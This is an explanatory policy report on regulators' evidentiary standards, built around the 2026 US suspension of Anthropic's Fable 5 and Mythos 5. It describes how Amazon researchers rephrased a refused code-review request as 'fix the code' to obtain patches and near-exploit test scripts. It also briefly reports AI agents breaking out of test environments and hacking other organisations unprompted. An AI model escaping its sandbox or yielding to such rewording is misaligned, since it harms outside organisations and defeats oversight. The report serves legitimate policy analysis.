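# What evidence regulators need before acting on AI developers' safety claims and misuse risks

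## What is a regulator being asked to judge?

Frontier AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and software, answer technical questions, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments worry that such a model may cause harm without anyone asking it to. They also worry about misuse, where someone deliberately uses the model to cause harm, such as by attacking a hospital's network.

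An official deciding whether to restrict a model because of misuse rarely has direct knowledge of the danger. The evidence comes from the company that built the model, its competitors and customers, or security researchers, and most of these sources have a stake in the decision. In June 2026, the US government acted on such evidence by imposing export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

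### Five claims that need different evidence

"This model is dangerous" can mean several things, and a regulator has to know which one somebody is asserting.

- The model has a dangerous capability. It can, say, find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a bank. The developer's own tests are the usual source.
- The safeguards hold. People who want the dangerous capability cannot get at it. This claim also comes mostly from the developer, sometimes with support from government testers.
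- Somebody has got past the safeguards. Outside researchers make this claim most often, and some of them work for rivals or business partners of the developer.
- Somebody has done harm with the model. The evidence lies in the developer's account records, and with victims and the police.
- Somebody has stolen the model or altered it. In that case the protections that the developer runs on its own servers may no longer apply.

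None of these claims proves the next. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A test of what the underlying model can do therefore doesn't establish what an ordinary Fable 5 customer can get it to do. Similarly, a successful bypass proves that one protection failed on one occasion, but not that what it unlocked was dangerous. And a criminal who used a model might have done just as well without it.

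### How developers protect a deployed model

Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse. They come in layers, which are easiest to see by following a request through them.

Access limits restrict who can use the model. When a user sends a request, a safety classifier, which is a separate and smaller AI system, checks it and blocks it if it classifies it as dangerous. If the request gets through, the model itself may still refuse it, because the developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests (safety tuning). The classifier also checks the model's answer and can block it. The developer later monitors past use by searching for patterns that suggest an attack, which requires keeping records. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of equal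 or greater capability, to improve its handling of malicious activity.

Anthropic concedes that no single layer gives perfect protection and relies on the combination, which security engineers call defence in depth. This matters when regulators read test results, because an attack that defeats the classifier may still be caught by monitoring, and a test of the model's refusals alone may understate how well the whole system works.

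Classifiers let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and as a result the model refused some reasonable requests from programmers. The margin also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because someone who gets a forbidden answer out of Fable 5 may have obtained something dangerous or only something Anthropic blocked as a precaution.

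A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Narrow jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, but safety researchers worry far more about universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic holds that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. The company has an obvious interest in that view, but it is also common among security researchers. If that view is right, a rule that restricted every model with a known jailbreak would eventually restrict every model.

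### Uplift, baseline and dual use

The danger of an unlocked behaviour depends on what the attacker could already do. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available, including other AI models. Those tools are the baseline.

The baseline changes over time. Anthropic's published draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks uses Log4Shell as an example, a severe flaw in logging software used across the internet that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same jailbreak and the same answer would provide no uplift today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. So a regulator who hears that a jailbroken model "found serious vulnerabilities" has learned little until somebody has tried the same task with the alternatives,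 and a comparison made a year ago may no longer hold.

Finding flaws in software is also the standard example of dual use, a capability that serves both harmless and harmful ends. A hospital's security team might ask a model to look for mistakes in its code, then repair what the model finds. An intruder can make the same request about the same code, word for word, then write an exploit, which is a program that uses a mistake to break in.

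Two UK government pilots with frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A government that cut off such a model would take a tool away from its own defenders as well as from criminals.

Developers have to draw a line inside this overlap. Anthropic says that it aims to block Fable 5 from writing exploits and from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It regards searching for flaws that other models can find as low-risk, though its safety margin still catches many such requests. This principle is sensible, but it means that the treatment of the same activity depends on a comparison between products, and the company that sells one of them initially runs that comparison.

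In penetration testing, professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic says that whether such work is proper or criminal depends on who is doing it and with what authority. A classifier given only the text of a request can hardly determine either. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit this use to people it can trust.

### Standard of proof and burden of proof

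The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a decision-maker may act. The burden of proof falls on the side that must produce the evidence, and that side loses if the evidence is lacking.

Suppose a town's health officer is thinking of closing a restaurant after several people have fallen ill. Her evidence might climb through four levels.

| Standard | What it takes | In the restaurant case |
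|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A specific fact that points to a problem, more than a hunch | A customer phones to say she fell ill after eating there |
| Reasonable basis | Facts from which a sensible official could conclude that the problem exists, even if others might disagree | The officer visits and finds raw chicken in a warm refrigerator |
| More likely than not | The evidence for outweighs the evidence against, if only slightly | A laboratory finds the same kind of bacterium in the chicken and in several patients |
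| Clear and convincing | A high probability that the claim is true | Genetic tests match the strain exactly, and the patients had eaten nowhere else in common |

The two most demanding standards in the table, "more likely than not" and "clear and convincing", come from civil courts. US courts decide most civil lawsuits by the "more likely than not" test, which the US Courts' glossary, as quoted in Public.Law's *standard of proof* entry, describes as "50 percent plus". Clear and convincing evidence must show that a fact is substantially more likely than not, as Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings* explains. Reasonable suspicion comes from criminal procedure, where it can justify a brief police stop. "Reasonable basis" is the loosest of the four terms, and its meaning varies between statutes. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require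 for a conviction, is stricter than all four. Laws that empower regulators often use other wording, which matches these standards only roughly.

Now suppose that the laboratory loses the samples. On the same evidence, the restaurant stays open if the officer has to prove that the kitchen is unsafe, but stays shut if the owner has to prove that it is safe, as an applicant for a new licence might. This burden of proof matters even more with AI models, because the developer holds most of the records and can run tests that nobody outside the company can repeat.

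The strength of the evidence and the size of the risk are different but easy to confuse. A regulator can be nearly certain that a model slightly increases the danger of cyberattacks, or only half convinced that it increases the danger enormously.

### Opening an inquiry and restricting a model

An inquiry uses a company's staff time and brings some bad publicity, while a restriction takes the model away from people who have done nothing wrong, some of whom may have built their work around it. The legal publisher Nolo notes that courts generally ask for stronger proof when the consequences are more serious. By the same reasoning, evidence that easily justifies an inquiry may be far too weak to justify a ban.

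The European Union's AI Act makes this kind of distinction. In the European Commission's published text, Article 90 lets a scientific panel send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, and the Commission may then assess the matter. Under Article 93, the Commission needs stronger grounds, a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation, before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk.

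A current case shows the early stage. In October 2026 the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The agents acted unprompted, so this is not misuse, but the procedure is much the same. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin within weeks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The inquiry had not yet led to any restrictions.

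Inquiries also matter because they produce the evidence a restriction would have to be based on. An authority that cannot demand documents or test a model must rely on what interested parties choose to provide.

### Who can compel a developer

The US Commerce Department can act through its control of exports. For example, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a given export. This power is blunt, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the June 2026 directive covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The same essay notes that the administration had only a voluntary framework for judging models when it acted.

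Different parts of the department hold its technical expertise and its power to compel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its AI testing body, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but does so under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The government has since renamed the center, and NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

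The US center is small for the job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November carried by ABC News, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The report also said the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could now alter or mute its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention.

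The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers of the official bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It is less clear whether the office has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

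Britain has the opposite problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's. The government may be moving to close this gap. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), in October 2026 it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

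State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can demand documents under consumer-protection laws and sue a developer. They generally cannot take a model off the market unless they persuade a judge to order it.

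## What evidence led the US government to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The US government acted mainly on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Neither Amazon nor the government has published it. Outsiders know its contents through Anthropic, officials who mostly spoke anonymously, and a security expert who got a copy from Anthropic.

### Before the launch

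Parts of the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before Amazon raised any concern. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of US companies access to its first Mythos model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The government later approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One of those additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

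According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that an organisation with Chinese Communist Party ties had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to take a step the NSA already favoured.

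The government and Anthropic were also in a dispute over military contracts. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says this dispute played no part in the export decision.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company says it had spent the preceding weeks red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak. The company says it made clear at launch that narrower jailbreaks should be expected.

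### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, gives the fullest description of the Amazon report. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic shared the report with her privately and that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

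By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and one of Anthropic's Opus models to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to fix the code instead, it produced patches. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

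Such a request is dual use because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. An attacker could use the same request to look for weak points, as Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'*. The test scripts are also dual use. A script that checks a repair by trying to trigger the original flaw can be close to a proof of concept, a short program showing that the flaw can be exploited. Moussouris acknowledged in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the scripts could become proof-of-concept code after further steps. Amazon's concerns centred on this ability, according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

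Anthropic's description of the finding changed somewhat between June 12 and June 30. Its first statement mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". In its later post, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company still classes the finding as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin. That classification is a little awkward because writing exploits is one of the things Anthropic says it wants Fable 5 not to do.

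Moussouris goes further and argues that the researchers did not bypass anything, since they made defensive requests and got defensive help. This is hard to reconcile with her own account of the experiment, in which Fable 5 refused a request in one wording and did much the same work in another. Anthropic also calls the method a bypass. Her argument that the researchers obtained little is stronger. She told the Washington Examiner that the paper discusses no new vulnerabilities in real code, so it doesn't show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in software that people use.

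Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she campaigned publicly for the government to lift the controls. Both are reasons for some caution about her conclusions. The administration responded by casting her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios, but that label has no bearing on whether she described the experiment correctly.

### How the report reached the White House

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. This gives Amazon a financial reason not to exaggerate a problem with Anthropic's flagship product, which probably made Amazon's warning more persuasive.

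Accounts differ on whether the government asked for Amazon's finding. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon first notified Anthropic, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. Amazon declines to discuss the matter.

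Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. The order that followed covered only Anthropic's models.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios did not name them or report what they had found, so it is unclear whether they had their own evidence or were passing on Amazon's.

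### The calls and the letter of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, White House Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that the request came around noon and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. He joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials.

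Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and carried less risk than a universal one. Anthropic also told the officials that the technique was relatively simple and that other models could produce the same results. Cairncross and Bessent were not persuaded. A White House official said that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". The official did not say what the NSA had tested or concluded. If the NSA first saw the findings after Jassy's call, it had about a day to examine them.

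Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. According to a copy obtained by Bloomberg News, it required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to users abroad or to foreign nationals anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Lawyers dispute whether export law allows such an order for a model that customers use over the internet. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, although the government had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 pm, less than four days after its launch.

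### Where the two accounts conflict

Sacks gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

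Albergotti (2026) reported a further reason the same weekend in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. According to a person familiar with the matter, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was, how it gained access, or how the White House learned of it.

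| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance before launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, an official told Axios | The government explicitly approved the release |
| Time to respond | Officials begged the company "for hours", one told Cai and Haslett | The government called at 1 pm and set a 90-minute deadline, a source told Axios |
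| Offer to work together | Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model and address the problem with the government | Nobody asked the company to work with the government |
| Anthropic's answer | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Sacks | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Evidence | The NSA looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had proof | The government gave only verbal evidence |
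| Seriousness | The bypass was neither simple nor minor, according to Sacks | The bypass was narrow and found minor, known flaws |
| Chinese access | Suspected access to Mythos was part of the reason | Officials never raised it in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls |

Some of these conflicts are smaller than they look. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived, so officials could have set a short deadline and still spent hours on the phone. But the accounts of what they said on those calls can't both be right, and nobody has released a recording or notes.

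A senior White House official backs part of Sacks's claim, telling Cai and Haslett that Amodei said he was unwilling to take the model down. Their article also reports that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to taking it down. It is reasonable to ask for time after just hearing of a threat without details, though this is frustrating for officials who think the threat is urgent.

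Anthropic's complaint about missing details also needs some qualification. Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, and Anthropic's executives argued about it on the calls, so they evidently knew roughly what the dispute was about. But they lacked a written statement from the government of what it had found and why this was dangerous, which they would have needed to answer it properly.

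Accounts from the company's side also differ somewhat about the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, while a source close to the company told Axios only that the government had received several notices of the release and did not object. Explicit approval would presumably mean that officials had judged the release, which a lack of objection does not establish.

The dispute over seriousness stems from a deeper disagreement about how to judge a hole in a model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Mythos, the underlying model, was the first to complete both of the test ranges on which UK AISI measures hacking ability, as Kahn notes. Someone who starts from that capability would find any hole in Fable 5's safeguards alarming because of what the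 model might do if they were bypassed. Anthropic instead judged the hole by what people had actually obtained through it.

### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic tested this by giving the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. Many less capable ones, it says, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it names three:

- Claude Opus 4.8, its own earlier model
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI

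It also checked the single exploit demonstration, which every model it tested could reproduce. Besides the three above, it tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration can't have been very demanding.

If these results are right, what Amazon's researchers obtained provided almost no uplift. Anthropic adds that other public models find the flaws without a bypass, which would make them easier to use for this purpose than Fable 5. The list also includes Kimi, a Chinese model, and a US export control does not stop anyone abroad from using it.

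Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it chose the models and ran the tests. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, offered some outside support, telling Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He is not neutral, because he organised an open letter from security experts against the controls. Anybody with a copy of the Amazon report could easily check the claim by repeating the comparison, because the other models are publicly available.

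The comparison shows that other models can match what Fable 5 did on the code in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with the same wording on harder code, where only a Mythos-class model can find the flaws. The other safeguards might have stopped it, or the request to fix code might have worked just as well. Amazon's report can't settle this if, as Moussouris says, it used only known and planted flaws.

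Neither side has published a test on difficult, previously unknown flaws, which could have shown whether the officials' fear was justified. The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the report revealed no special danger, but it does not show that the technique was harmless.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met senior officials in person for the first time on Monday 15 June, according to Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no developer can build. Herrera and Nolan, citing Politico, report that by Thursday the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging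 when future jailbreaks are dangerous.

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it relies on access limits, and the government could decide who got access, whereas anyone can sign up for Fable 5.

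The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic describes its commitments in more detail:

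- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government testers get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- The company will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
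- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is notable because the government's framework for testing models before release was voluntary.

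Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so regulators can't use it to judge how well the classifier would handle new wordings.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. The fix therefore probably does little to hinder an attacker looking for simple flaws like those in the report, though Opus 4.8 is probably a weaker substitute than the comparison suggests when the flaws are harder to find.

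Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this has happened, and that the organisations that most need help will mostly never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so it is hard to judge how large the effect is.

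Government testers examined the safeguards during the suspension. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this summary is accurate, it considerably weakens the government's case, because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But it is Anthropic's paraphrase of the researchers' view, written on the day the government lifted the controls.

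### What never became public

Much of the evidence that would settle these disagreements remains unpublished:

- the Amazon report itself, including the number of attempts, how often they succeeded, and how Mythos and Opus did on the same code
- the NSA's assessment of Amazon's findings
- the names of the other companies that called officials, and what they reported
- the basis for the suspicion that a China-linked group had reached Mythos
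- CAISI's test results
- the prompts and trial counts behind Anthropic's comparison tests and its 99% figure

The NSA's assessment is probably the most important of these because it is the only technical check that officials have said they made before the order. If the agency got Fable 5 to do something that weaker models cannot, the government had a much better case than the public record suggests. But the agency may have only confirmed that Amazon's prompts worked, which Anthropic did not dispute.

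## What must a regulator show under current law?

A regulator must show very little under the power the US government used in June. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a private letter that contained no evidence, and Congress has closed the usual route for challenging such a decision in court. Other powers over AI developers require better evidence, but most of them don't allow a regulator to take a model off the market.

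### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls usually work through public lists. Once Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists an item, such as an advanced chip, exporters need a licence to send it to certain countries. Commerce can also bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, naming particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

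Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence (15 CFR 744.22) and a statute about emerging technologies (50 USC 4817(b)(1)).

Under the general rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, exporters need a licence if they know that an item is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries. BIS can also require a licence by letter if there is an "unacceptable risk" of the item ending up with military intelligence in one of these countries. It doesn't have to show that anyone has diverted an item or tried to. The regulation sets no level of probability and does not require BIS to give its reasons, so the standard for a letter is arguably looser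 than reasonable suspicion.

Once the letter arrives, the burden moves to the company, which must apply for a licence and disclose everything it knows about any military-intelligence use of the item. BIS reviews the application with a "presumption of denial".

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The regulation names this risk. But he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

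Amazon's jailbreak fits this test awkwardly. The regulation is about who might obtain an item, so a jailbreak matters only if it gives a foreign intelligence service something it couldn't otherwise get. The suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos fits much better. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. The firm also notes that there is no precedent for requiring a licence on these grounds for every country and use.

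The statute on emerging technologies looks more demanding. In FindLaw's copy, it requires the President to run an interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hurt its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread, and they must give the public notice and a chance to comment. The Secretary can then control a technology "identified pursuant to" this process, including by sending a letter to one company, so on a plain reading the technology has to be identified before the letter is sent.

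On 18 June, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Republican and two Democratic House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. They also asked what evidentiary thresholds the department had applied, which red-team reports it had relied on, and whether other public models had the same capability. The last question bears directly on the statute's test of whether controls would limit a technology's spread.

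Lutnick was hardly more specific when he restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He presumably meant the limits on who could use the model.

### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls and only the answer crosses the border. Export law covers sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", where somebody in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national. Many lawyers doubt that answering a customer's question counts as either.

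BIS has agreed with them in the past. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology. Mayer Brown points out that companies rely widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website after the June letter. The House also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

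Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the word "release". In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5's users never see its code, architecture or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But ordinary software raises a similar problem, according to the essay. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

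Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal framework at least plausible, though he doubts that it stretches to all remote use. He separates what Commerce might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case of technology, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes some of what a model could tell an attacker.
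- **Any use of the model at all.** The June letter appears to have gone this far, and the legal basis is weakest here.

The evidence Commerce needs depends on which theory applies. If Commerce may control only dangerous answers, it needs to know whether Fable 5 gives them to people, so the quality of the safeguards is central. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. If any use of the model is an export, Commerce does not need to know whether the model gives dangerous answers. The Harvard essay notes that the letter named the two models but did not mention particular answers or any controlled items those answers might help someone build.

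In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that it is prudent to stop a deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. That approach is reasonable when the danger is uncertain, but it assumes that there was a deemed export to stop. Those who doubt the government's case have the better argument under the rules as BIS has explained them so far.

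### What a court could review

People who think a US agency has acted on poor evidence normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court examines the agency's record and can strike down the decision as arbitrary. But Section 4821 of Title 50 of the US Code exempts nearly everything Commerce does under the export control statute from the Act's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. Civil penalties are one exception, so a company that ignored a letter would get a hearing before Commerce fined it.

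A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument rarely works, and the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). A court challenge over whether using a model is an export would probably take this form, so Commerce might win even with the weaker reading of its own rules.

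The exemption does not obviously excuse Commerce from the notice and comment that the emerging-technology statute itself requires. That statute also bars the Secretary from using it to control anything described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay treats this protection as limiting sanctions but not export controls, yet the provision Lutnick cited incorporates it. It is unsettled whether a chatbot or its answers are informational materials.

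Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to strike down the directive. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed that Fable 5 was integral to its platform and that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never decided whether the directive was lawful.

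Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon suggests how judges treat thin evidence in a national security case. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, calling the record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. They had argued that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models inside military systems, but then conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other company's. Their remaining reason was that they did not trust a company that criticised them in the press.

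The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation arbitrary.

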